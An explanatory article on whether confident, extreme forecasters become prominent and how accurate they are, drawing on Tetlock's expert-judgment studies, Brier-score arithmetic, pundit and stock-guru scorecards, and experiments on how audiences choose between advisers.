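# Why Confident, Extreme Forecasters Become Prominent, and How Accurate They Are

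## What makes a forecast confident, extreme or accurate

Newspapers, broadcasters, companies and governments pay experts for predictions. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested such predictions by collecting them and later comparing them with the outcomes. They have repeatedly found that people who make bold, confident predictions attract attention, and in several studies these people were either no more accurate than their less visible colleagues or less accurate. The same question about accuracy now arises in artificial intelligence, where prominent people give their P(doom), an informal name for their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

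The result is surprising if expert opinion works like an ordinary market. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had spent twenty years scoring political experts, sided more with skeptics of that idea in his 2006 column *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?*, which the Jerusalem Post ran as *The problem with punditry*. In the hopeful view, experts compete for the attention of the mass media, who are discriminating buyers, so competition should keep pundits with poor records off the opinion pages. Skeptics reply that the media cater to popular prejudice, so fame could go with worse forecasts.

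The hopeful view's weak point is its assumption that buyers are "discriminating". Buyers can reward accuracy only if they can see it, and Tetlock pointed out that no society has a widely trusted way of measuring its pundits' accuracy. Buyers must also want accuracy. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson repeated a reporter's account that a large media firm in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers were not interested. This account is hearsay, but it fits Hanson's own experience of offering companies cheaper and more accurate forecasts and finding few takers.

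### Keeping score

A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a defined event happens by a defined date. "Expect turbulence in the Gulf" gives no probability, defined event or date, so nobody can score it. Tetlock got scoreable answers by asking experts to rate three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Each expert spread ten points over the three outcomes, as Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, so putting all ten on one outcome amounted to certainty.

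A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated chances imply, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance occur. Weather forecasters are about as well calibrated as any profession, according to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, who credit explicit predictions and quick, clear feedback. Political experts are poorly calibrated. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when his experts were 90 percent confident of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. Overconfidence here means stating chances closer to 0 or 100 percent than the outcomes justify. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish this excess precision from overestimating one's own performance and from overrating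 oneself relative to others, and a person can have one of these faults without the rest.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows only the base rate, meaning how often comparable events have happened in the past, can give that figure every time and be calibrated without telling anyone which events to worry about. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher chances to events that happen than to those that do not.

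The Brier score reflects both. It is the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1. Many tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so published scores are not always directly comparable. For example, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives 0.125 for a 75 percent forecast of an event that happens, while the scale used here gives 0.0625.

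A standard piece of algebra, which *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) traces to Murphy in 1973, splits the average score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score the base-rate forecaster would get, and it is the same for everyone answering the same questions. If 30 of 100 events happen, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose a knowledgeable person can sort these events into two groups of 50, with 5 happening in one group and 25 in the other.

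| Forecaster | Chances stated | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 30% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorts the events, states honest chances | 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Sorts them equally well, exaggerates | 0% and 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The exaggerator in the table has some knowledge but scores worse than someone who has none. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats a forecast as useful only when its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration, and the exaggerator narrowly fails that test. A poor score for a famous expert may therefore mean either that the expert knows little or that the expert knows a fair amount but overstates it.

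### Confident and extreme are different things

A confident forecast is close to 0 or 100 percent. An extreme forecast is far from the base rate or from the consensus, which is the average or median forecast of a group. People call both kinds "bold", but a forecast is often one without being the other. A 98 percent chance that a stable democracy holds its next scheduled election is confident but not extreme. A P(doom) of 50 percent has the lowest possible confidence, but it is extreme if most people asked say 5 percent. A confident forecast has to be extreme only when the consensus is near 50 percent.

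Each study tends to measure either extremity or confidence, or a stand-in for one of them. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, summarizes work that measures how far economists' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation were from conventional wisdom. Each forecast is a single figure with no probability attached, so it doesn't show how sure the economist was. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tried to measure confidence. They collected 1.6 million predictions about baseball games from Twitter and graded confidence by the strength of the verb, so "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident and "will beat" did not. This measures tone, and a fan who writes "destroy" may be predicting a lopsided score rather than a near-certain win. Gardner and Tetlock come closest to measuring confidence itself. They report that Tetlock's hedgehogs,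 his label for experts who apply one big idea everywhere, were far more likely to call things "certain" or "impossible" than his foxes, who combine many partial ideas.

A forecast can be confident or extreme and still be good. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* repeats the usual advice to forecasters, which is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 99 percent chance, and sees 99 of them happen, has done about as well as anyone can. A forecaster with better information than the crowd should disagree with it.

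Confidence in a claim also differs from confidence as a trait. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. People were more likely to be right when they were confident in a particular judgment, but those with more confidence in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong. The study did not test forecasts, but it suggests that audiences could be misled when they take a person's self-assured manner as evidence about the claim.

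### What exaggeration costs

Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise the score is p². The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) derives this formula with p and q swapped. No amount of skill can remove the q(1 − q) term. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for stating a probability p that differs from q, and it is zero only when p equals q. If q is replaced with the forecaster's own belief, the formula shows that stating that belief gives the best expected score. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

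Many natural-looking scoring methods don't encourage forecasters to announce the probability they believe. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, a person who believed 70 percent and announced a probability p would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, and would do best by announcing 100 percent. A tally of right and wrong calls, which most informal reputations rest on, is no better, because it treats forecasts of 70 and 95 percent alike.

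Suppose the true probability q is 0.7. The honest forecaster states 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.21. The exaggerator states 0.95 and has an expected score of 0.0625 + 0.21 = 0.2725, about 30 percent worse. But if the event happens, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the exaggerator 0.0025. If it does not, they score 0.49 and 0.9025. An onlooker who sees only one event will therefore see the exaggerator do better 70 percent of the time. Even a miss does not prove that the exaggerator was overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 95 percent will also be wrong one time in twenty.

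Repetition helps, slowly. On a run of independent questions like this one, the exaggerator stays ahead as long as more than 82.5 percent of the events happen. The chance of that is about 15 percent after ten questions and about 2 percent after fifty. Smaller faults take longer to show. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from a forecasting platform, simulated a perfect forecaster against one whose numbers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 questions the worse forecaster won about 24 percent of the time. (The simulation used the logarithmic score, another proper rule.)

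Luck matters more in a forecasting contest when there are more contestants. Aldous imagines 100 events that each have a true probability of 50 percent. A perfect forecaster says 50 percent for every event and scores exactly 25, where lower is better. A contestant who says 40 or 60 percent at random has an expected score of 26, but has roughly a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among 300 contestants with errors of various sizes, some will make errors that the outcomes happen to favor. In Aldous's main simulation, which used events with a range of true probabilities, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestant never won.

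That result depends on the best contestants being nearly perfect, and it weakens as the whole field gets worse. It also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous concedes is unrealistic for people reading the same news. Results from real tournaments are more encouraging. Mellers and colleagues scored more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years and found individual skill surprisingly consistent. A long scored record therefore helps show how skilled a forecaster is, but a pundit known for two or three memorable calls has no such record.

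### Measuring prominence

Prominence means how often the press quotes or broadcasts a forecaster, and how often the public follows or searches for one. Researchers can't measure it directly. They can ask experts how often journalists contact them, but experts may misremember or exaggerate out of vanity, and a call from a local paper counts as much as an appearance on national television.

Search hits are easier to collect. In *Does Accurate Forecasting Get Attention?*, LeCompte compared 60 stock market gurus' shares of correct calls with the number of Google results for their names in July 2011. Each search included the phrase "stock market" to screen out namesakes. The correlation was −0.05, effectively none. LeCompte warns that hit counts jump with the news and with changes to the search engine. They also include ridicule. The share of correct calls doesn't reflect how confident each call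 was, so the test could not have detected overconfidence.

Follower counts measure prominence that doesn't depend on an editor's choices. Smith and Wooten chose Twitter for this reason. If amateurs with no television network behind them also gain followers by sounding sure, then television producers cannot be the whole explanation. But people follow a former player for reasons unrelated to predictions, and an account keeps followers who stopped reading long ago. Quotation counts measure what editors choose, but one agency story reprinted in forty papers looks like forty decisions, and an old forecast can keep being quoted after the forecaster has abandoned it.

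All of these are usually snapshots. A snapshot can show that famous forecasters are overconfident without showing which came first.

### Three explanations

Forecasters differ in temperament, and audiences and editors may select the confident ones, without any forecaster having to change a forecast. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when they had to compete with one another. Selection by customers does not obviously explain that increase, so people may be adjusting what they say to the market.

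Luck could make extreme forecasters prominent even if the public had no preference for confidence. If the public remembers whoever predicted a crash, only people who make extreme predictions can become famous that way. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgment. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions.

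Publicity can also change what people state. A strategic forecast differs from the forecaster's private belief because of what the forecaster hopes to gain by publishing it, such as attention, a client or a change of policy. The forecast is signaling when its aim is partly to show something about the forecaster, such as loyalty or seriousness, or to move others to act. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honesty only in someone who wants a good expected score. LeCompte describes a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which forecasters whose rewards depend on beating their rivals do best by stating extreme probabilities. Aldous also notes that a contestant who cares only about winning should not report truthfully.

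Selection and luck can leave the public hearing from an unrepresentative set of forecasters even if every forecaster believes their own numbers. Under the publicity explanation, forecasters may not believe the numbers they publish. Each explanation also needs different evidence. Selection can be studied through how people choose between advisers, luck through the later record of people who made one famous correct forecast, and publicity by comparing the forecasts people make under their own names with those they make anonymously.

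## How accurate prominent forecasters have been

The belief that famous experts forecast badly comes largely from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). But most of the book is about political experts in general, and only a small part deals with fame. Other researchers have since scored the forecasts of people who were already famous, including newspaper columnists, senators and stock market commentators.

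### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock began asking for forecasts in the mid-1980s and had collected the last by 2003. Some questions fell within an expert's specialty and others outside it. The questions had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent.

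Accounts of the study differ on its size, probably because each answer consisted of three probabilities, one for each possible outcome. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give a total of 82,361 forecasts, while others give about 28,000. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, so the larger figure seems to be the number of probabilities and the smaller one the number of answers. The Journal of Accountancy describes the 82,361 as questions, which would mean about 290 per expert, but the true average was probably nearer 97.

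Tetlock scored the experts for calibration and discrimination and compared them with several benchmarks. The simplest, nicknamed the chimp, always gives the three outcomes equal chances. The others were Berkeley undergraduates, professionals answering outside their own fields (Tetlock's "dilettantes"), simple rules that assume the recent past will continue, and statistical models.

On average, Tetlock's experts barely beat chance. Popular accounts often say they did worse. The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* repeats a reviewer's line that people who study the world for a living are poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys. In Wired, Lehrer wrote that the average pundit picked the correct outcome less than a third of the time. These accounts have some basis, since Tschoegl and Armstrong report that when the outcomes were "better", "same" and "worse", experts frequently did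 worse than they would have by assigning equal probabilities to all three. But Tetlock's experts assigned probabilities to three outcomes rather than picking one, and a person who knows a good deal can still score worse than an equal split.

The nickname "chimp" also makes the equal split sound easier to beat than it is. An equal split over three outcomes always gets a Brier score of 0.22, averaged over the outcomes. A real chimp throwing darts would put 100 percent on whichever outcome it hit, and would average 0.44. The equal split scores better because its probabilities are never extreme. It has no discrimination, so an expert who has some can lose to it only through poor calibration, like the exaggerator in the earlier example.

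The experts did much worse against the other rivals that used data. Rules that extrapolated from the recent past beat them, and the statistical models beat them by a wide margin. *Book Review* (2019) quotes Tetlock's figures: the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20 percent of the variability in outcomes, while models that combine several past values of the relevant variables averaged 47 percent. (The same review tells its readers that experts are wrong 80 to 90 percent of the time. That does not follow, because a share of variability is not a rate of correct answers.)

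The experts lost partly because they expected too much change. In his chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, LeCompte reports that forecasters overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and that specialists did this more than dilettantes. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did better than the undergraduates, whom popular accounts rarely mention and whose results Collins calls "truly woeful."

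Specialist knowledge sometimes improves forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analyzed forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. They found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter run.

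### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts consistently forecast better than others. Tetlock found that their thinking style mattered, while years of experience and working on their own subject made little difference. He placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse, to foxes, who drew on many ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, but even the most foxlike experts were much less accurate than the statistical models.

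Foxes learned about equally from success and failure, while hedgehogs learned about four times as much from success. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome was under their own view of the world and under a rival view, then used their answers to calculate how much they should revise their beliefs afterwards. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs made 19 percent of the revision they should have, and foxes made 59 percent. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80 percent and foxes 60 percent. Someone who updates like a hedgehog will tend to grow more confident over a career even with a mediocre record.

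LeCompte reports that hedgehogs' boldest forecasts were wrong more often than right. Hedgehogs replied that bold forecasters will be wrong more often, but their correct forecasts may be valuable enough to make up for the errors. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for correct extreme forecasts. He also adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions, which helped both hedgehogs and foxes, and gave partial credit for near misses, which helped hedgehogs more because they had more misses. Hedgehogs matched foxes only when these adjustments were implausibly large.

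The worst results came from people who expected dramatic change. In his 2006 column, Tetlock describes "boomsters", whose ten-year forecasts included Middle East peace and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. They assigned a 65 percent probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15 percent of the time. "Doomsters", who expected countries such as Canada, Nigeria and Belgium to break up, assigned a 70 percent probability to bleak outcomes that happened 12 percent of the time.

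Those probabilities are not especially confident, but they are extreme because they are so far from the base rate, and that hurts their accuracy. If every boomster forecast had been exactly 65 percent, the Brier score on those outcomes would have been 0.38, compared with 0.16 for forecasting 33 percent every time (lower is better). The doomsters would have scored 0.44, compared with 0.15 for the same constant 33 percent. On these outcomes, then, the popular story that a chimp would beat the forecasters is right.

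Hedgehogs did better as a group than as individuals. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' average beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70 percent of individual foxes. Hedgehogs made larger mistakes, but in different directions, so averaging cancelled them out. Television viewers get little benefit from this because they hear one hedgehog at a time.

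Foxes' open-mindedness apparently helped them less when they were asked to consider vivid, detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, into many such scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among foxes. When the foxes then adjusted their numbers to add up properly, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

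### What Tetlock found about fame

The clearest figures on fame come from a short passage in *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, here about 14 percent for overconfidence and 8 percent for the limelight. Balanced thinkers were somewhat less famous, but with a correlation this weak there must have been many exceptions.

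Both figures are correlations with balanced thinking, and the correlation between fame and overconfidence can't be calculated from them. If balanced thinking were the only link between fame and overconfidence, their correlation would be .37 × .28, or about .10. If there are other links, it could be much higher or even negative. Tetlock found that it was positive. In *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of the book, Menand quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. The only measure of prominence Tetlock mentions in his column is Google hits. He writes that hedgehogs get more of them but gives no numbers.

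The evidence that fame goes with lower overall accuracy is less direct. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the more famous experts in the study were less accurate. Princeton University Press's summary of the study more cautiously describes an inverse relationship between good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits. If famous experts were more overconfident but knew as much as the others, they would still score somewhat worse, because overconfidence damages calibration.

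Thinking style was the characteristic that separated good forecasters from bad ones in Tetlock's study. Fame matters in his account mainly because the media like the hedgehog style. An article from Marquette University Law School wrongly states that fame was "the only consistent predictor" of accuracy.

Tetlock thought that overconfidence and fame were connected in both directions, with journalists seeking out quotable experts and overconfident experts seeking out journalists. The experts in his study were overconfident even in a survey with nothing at stake in public, which is some evidence against the possibility that experts are only exaggerating for an audience. Some hedgehogs said that their real aim was to influence the debate or to give reporters the sound bites they wanted, but Tetlock found that this motive was unrelated both to being a hedgehog and to accuracy. This favors the view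 that the media select people who are already overconfident, although habits learned on television could carry over into a private survey.

### Objections to the study

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but objected on Econlib (2005) that its questions were deliberately difficult and controversial. In a second Econlib post (2007), he wrote that they were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock avoided what he called "dumb questions", which most experts would get right and many other people would get wrong. He also offered only sensible answers. Collins points out that nobody could choose GDP growth of a million percent, so even a chimp's guesses were reasonable.

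Caplan is right that the comparison with the chimp doesn't show that experts know nothing, because the questions were difficult. But his objection doesn't affect most of the other comparisons. Foxes and hedgehogs answered the same kinds of questions, as did famous and obscure experts. The extrapolation rules were also tested on the difficult questions, and they still beat the experts.

Caplan also complained, with some justification, that Tetlock did too little to stop demagogues from misusing his results. Speaking to Knowledge at Wharton about the 2017 edition, Tetlock recalled that the British politician Michael Gove had cited the findings while campaigning for Brexit, which most experts opposed. Tetlock's own view in that interview is closer to Caplan's than the slogans suggest. He thinks political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, but go wrong when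 they act as if they were equally good at forecasting.

Other critics defended the hedgehogs. The journal Critical Review held a symposium on the book in 2010, and Tetlock wrote a reply. The economist John Cochrane also defended the hedgehogs a year later. Gardner and Tetlock responded in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his arguments had already been considered in either the book or the symposium.

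Tschoegl and Armstrong offer the most practical defense of hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's fund-manager clients. They wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one, so they consulted several forecasters. Tschoegl says it would be fair to describe their method as talking to four foxes, an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic hedgehog, then taking the average and the spread. A hedgehog who drifted toward the consensus would be no use to such a client. This argument works for people who hear both hedgehogs and know why they are consulting each, but it doesn't show that either hedgehog's probability estimates are good.

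In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock concedes that hedgehogs would be over-represented in any list of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the last fifty years, but says that foxes are right more often. Anyone who judges experts by their most famous success will therefore tend to choose hedgehogs.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a contributor to the symposium, thought Tetlock had been unfair to forecasting models rather than to people. In *Judging Judgment*, he argued that certain models had outperformed both expert judgment and rival models, and that they had a record in peer-reviewed publications, government and business. If so, the human experts look worse, because better forecasts were available.

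### Columnists, politicians and talk-show guests

Most of Tetlock's experts were not household names, but five students at Hamilton College in New York State graded people who were. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011) reports scores for 26 columnists, politicians and television guests. The students chose them at random from a list of 22 widely read columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the Sunday talk shows of the three big American networks. Between September 2007 and December 2008, the 26 made 472 predictions that the students could check.

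A correct prediction earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedged one counted as zero. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores could range from −10 to 10. Paul Krugman, the economist and New York Times columnist, came first. Of his 17 predictions, 15 were right, one was wrong and one was hedged, which gave him a score of 8.2.

By the students' calculations, only six of the 26 people were statistically better than a coin toss. Hamilton College publicized the result as nine people who could beat a coin toss. Nine people scored above 5, which put them in the students' top group, "the Good", but three of them were not statistically better than a coin. One of those three, the columnist Kathleen Parker, had made just six predictions and got four right.

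The calculations also have problems. For each person, the students calculated the probability of getting exactly as many predictions right by guessing as the person did. The usual test uses the probability of getting at least that many right. The students described their method as more conservative, but it makes the test easier to pass. The same six people still pass under the usual test. The students also counted hedged predictions as failures, which makes the test harder. Without them, eight of the nine would pass.

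Failing the test is weak evidence that a person lacks skill, because the samples were small. Each person made 18 predictions on average, and it takes at least 13 correct out of 18 to do statistically better than a coin flip. Someone whose true accuracy is 60 percent would get 13 or more right only about one time in five.

A coin flip is also a poor benchmark, because many of the successful predictions were easy, as the students admitted. Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, who came second, got credit for predicting that a huge number of American troops would be in Iraq for a long time. Getting that right doesn't show foresight, because a forecaster who gave the base rate would have got it right too.

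In the students' statistical analysis, liberals were more accurate than conservatives, people with law degrees did worse than those without, and predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow" came true less often than others. The liberals' advantage was partly due to the year, because politicians mostly predicted that their own side would win, and in 2008 the Democrats did. The students give the same explanation for Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi, who both finished near the top. A single election can settle dozens of such predictions, so they are not independent evidence of skill. The advantage remained when the students left out predictions about elections, but the remaining predictions still covered a financial crisis under a Republican president, which may also have favored liberals.

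The study cannot show whether these people were less accurate than obscure experts, because it included none. It also cannot show whether they were overconfident. The students rated the strength of each speaker's language from 1 ("cannot happen") to 5 ("will happen"), but the final score treated "probably" and "certainly" the same, so nobody lost points for exaggerating. The study was also a student project, and its text and figures do not always agree. For example, the text lists 29 predictions for David Brooks of the New York Times, but his table lists 19.

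### Stock market commentators

Financial commentary is easier to score, because commentators make many predictions and the outcomes are soon known. For several years LeCompte's firm, CXO Advisory, graded the public forecasts of well-known stock market "gurus". LeCompte compared the accuracy of 60 gurus with their number of Google results. On average, they were right 48.0 percent of the time. When LeCompte weighted each guru by number of Google results, the average fell to 46.4 percent, a difference too small to mean much.

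These records show no clear correlation between fame and accuracy, but they cover only 60 people, so there could still be a modest one. The measured correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.21. That range is just wide enough to include a relationship as strong as the one Tetlock found between balanced thinking and prominence.

David Bailey and colleagues reanalyzed the CXO records in *Evaluation and Ranking of Market Forecasters* (2017), using 6,627 forecasts by 68 people. A simple tally counts a vague remark about next week the same as a specific prediction about next year, so they gave more weight to specific and longer-term forecasts. The overall result changed little, with about two-thirds of the forecasters still scoring below 50 percent.

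The tally may overstate the gurus' skill, since stock markets rise more often than they fall. If a prediction of a rise counts as correct whenever the market goes up, someone with no skill who always predicts a rise will be right more than half the time over a long period. On the other hand, some gurus publish forecasts mainly to accompany advice about risk, and the tally doesn't measure the quality of that advice.

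Market forecasters are overconfident as well as inaccurate. *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, 2010) found that the ranges forecasters predicted for the market were too narrow. The forecasters widened their ranges after a failure by as much as they narrowed them after a success, so they responded to evidence more fairly than Tetlock's hedgehogs. Yet those with more market experience were more overconfident. The study did not look at fame, but it suggests that prominent forecasters might be overconfident partly because they have usually been in the business longer, even if nobody selects them for overconfidence.

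The strongest evidence that an audience can favor bad forecasters comes from social media. In *Finfluencers* (2023), Ali Kakhbod and colleagues examined the investment tips of tens of thousands of people on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They estimated each person's skill by comparing the later returns of the recommended stocks with the returns normally expected of such stocks. By their estimate, 28 percent of these financial influencers were skilled, and their tips beat this benchmark by 2.6 percent a month. Another 16 percent had no skill. The remaining 56 percent had "negative skill", meaning that their tips did worse than the benchmark, by 2.3 percent a month on average.

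The influencers with negative skill had more followers than the skilled ones, and more effect on what small investors bought and sold. This direct comparison of popular and unpopular forecasters covers far more people than LeCompte's. The paper's explanation is that people follow those who already think as they do, which would let bad advice spread even if nobody preferred confidence. Experiments in which people choose between advisers can separate these two explanations better than follower counts can.

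The result may not apply to other kinds of pundit, such as newspaper columnists, because anyone can post on StockTwits without an editor's approval. The study also measures skill by returns, so it does not show whether the popular influencers were more confident than the rest or only more mistaken.

### Which studies compare the famous with the obscure

To show that prominent forecasters are worse than others, a study has to include the others. Only some of these do.

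| Study | People scored | Measure of fame | Are less prominent people included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | 284 political experts | Media demand | Yes | Experts in demand were more overconfident |
| Donaldson and colleagues | 26 columnists, politicians and guests | None; all were prominent | No | Six to eight of the top nine beat a coin, depending on the test |
| LeCompte | 60 market gurus | Google results | Partly; all had a public following | No clear relationship with accuracy |
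| Bailey and colleagues | 68 market forecasters | None | No | About two-thirds scored below 50 percent |
| Kakhbod and colleagues | Tens of thousands of StockTwits users | Followers | Yes | Users with negative skill had more followers |

The two studies with no measure of fame can help an audience judge how much to trust the forecasters it already hears. They cannot show whether fame is related to accuracy, since obscure forecasters might have done just as badly. LeCompte compared more and less famous gurus, but all of them were well known enough for CXO Advisory to grade. If fame matters mostly when a forecaster first becomes a public figure, that comparison would not detect its effect.

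The studies that do include obscure forecasters disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Tetlock's result is about overconfidence, which LeCompte could not have detected by counting correct calls.

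## Why audiences and editors prefer confident forecasters

Tetlock found that experts in demand were more overconfident than their colleagues. A fairly charitable explanation for the demand is that audiences take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Someone who hears an economist predict a recession can't check the prediction yet, and probably has no record of the economist's earlier ones, but can hear how sure the economist sounds. Listeners rely on that confidence because people who know a subject tend to be surer about it than people who are guessing.

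### When confidence is a fair guide

Banerjee and colleagues' headline study suggests that the shortcut of judging accuracy by confidence works best when comparing forecasts by the same person. If a forecaster says "almost certainly" about one election and "perhaps" about another, the first forecast is probably more reliable. Comparing two forecasters is harder, because some people sound sure about everything.

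Courts have struggled with this problem for decades. In 1972 the US Supreme Court treated an eyewitness's confidence as an important guide to the accuracy of an identification. But Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, Wixted and Wells later concluded that confidence is informative only when a witness first makes an identification, before repeated identifications and other influences inflate it. This research is about memory, not prediction, but a commentator who repeats a forecast on ten programs may similarly become more confident in it.

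Confidence is also easy to fake. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that in some earlier experiments, advisers earned rewards when the people they advised got the right answer. They had a reason to sound confident only when they knew something, so listeners were sensible to follow them. Many professional advisers earn money when somebody buys or follows their advice, whether or not it is good, so their confidence deserves less trust.

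Audiences sometimes misjudge how confident a forecast is. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) compares a forecaster who gives team A a 70 percent chance of winning with one who gives it 30 percent. People thought the 70 percent forecaster was more confident, more thorough and more trustworthy. But if there are no draws, 30 percent for team A is 70 percent for its opponent, so the two forecasts are equally confident. People apparently took a low number for the named event as a sign that the forecaster was unsure. A forecaster who honestly gives a dramatic event a 5 percent chance would therefore start at a disadvantage.

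### Choosing between advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested the heuristic in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

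In the study by Sah and colleagues, the two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to the probability, so 65 percent became 80 percent. Both advisers were right on 18 of 24 predictions. Even so, in the third experiment their confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought each had made.

The students had some reason to prefer the overconfident adviser, who, like the exaggerator in the earlier example, usually came closer to the outcome, on 18 of the 24 stocks. If the moderate adviser had said 75 percent every time and the overconfident one 90 percent, the moderate adviser's Brier score would have been only slightly better, at 0.19 against 0.21, a difference hardly anyone would notice without calculating it.

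In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore report experiments in which advisers sold advice to customers. *Being An Expert Doesn't Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) reposts a New Scientist account of an experiment of this kind. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, after seeing how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The guessers preferred confident advisers and were willing to overlook a poor record.

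In a further study by Radzevick and Moore, competition drove overconfidence even when advisers varied in quality. This makes sense if customers can't see quality before they buy, because a good adviser who sounds modest then looks like a bad one.

### What happens when people see the errors

A mistake can damage a confident witness's credibility more than an uncertain witness's. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, report two experiments, which Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes in more detail. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admittedly uncertain, and in half the versions also gave the wrong time for when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the sure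 witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness made the mistake as when a sure one made none.

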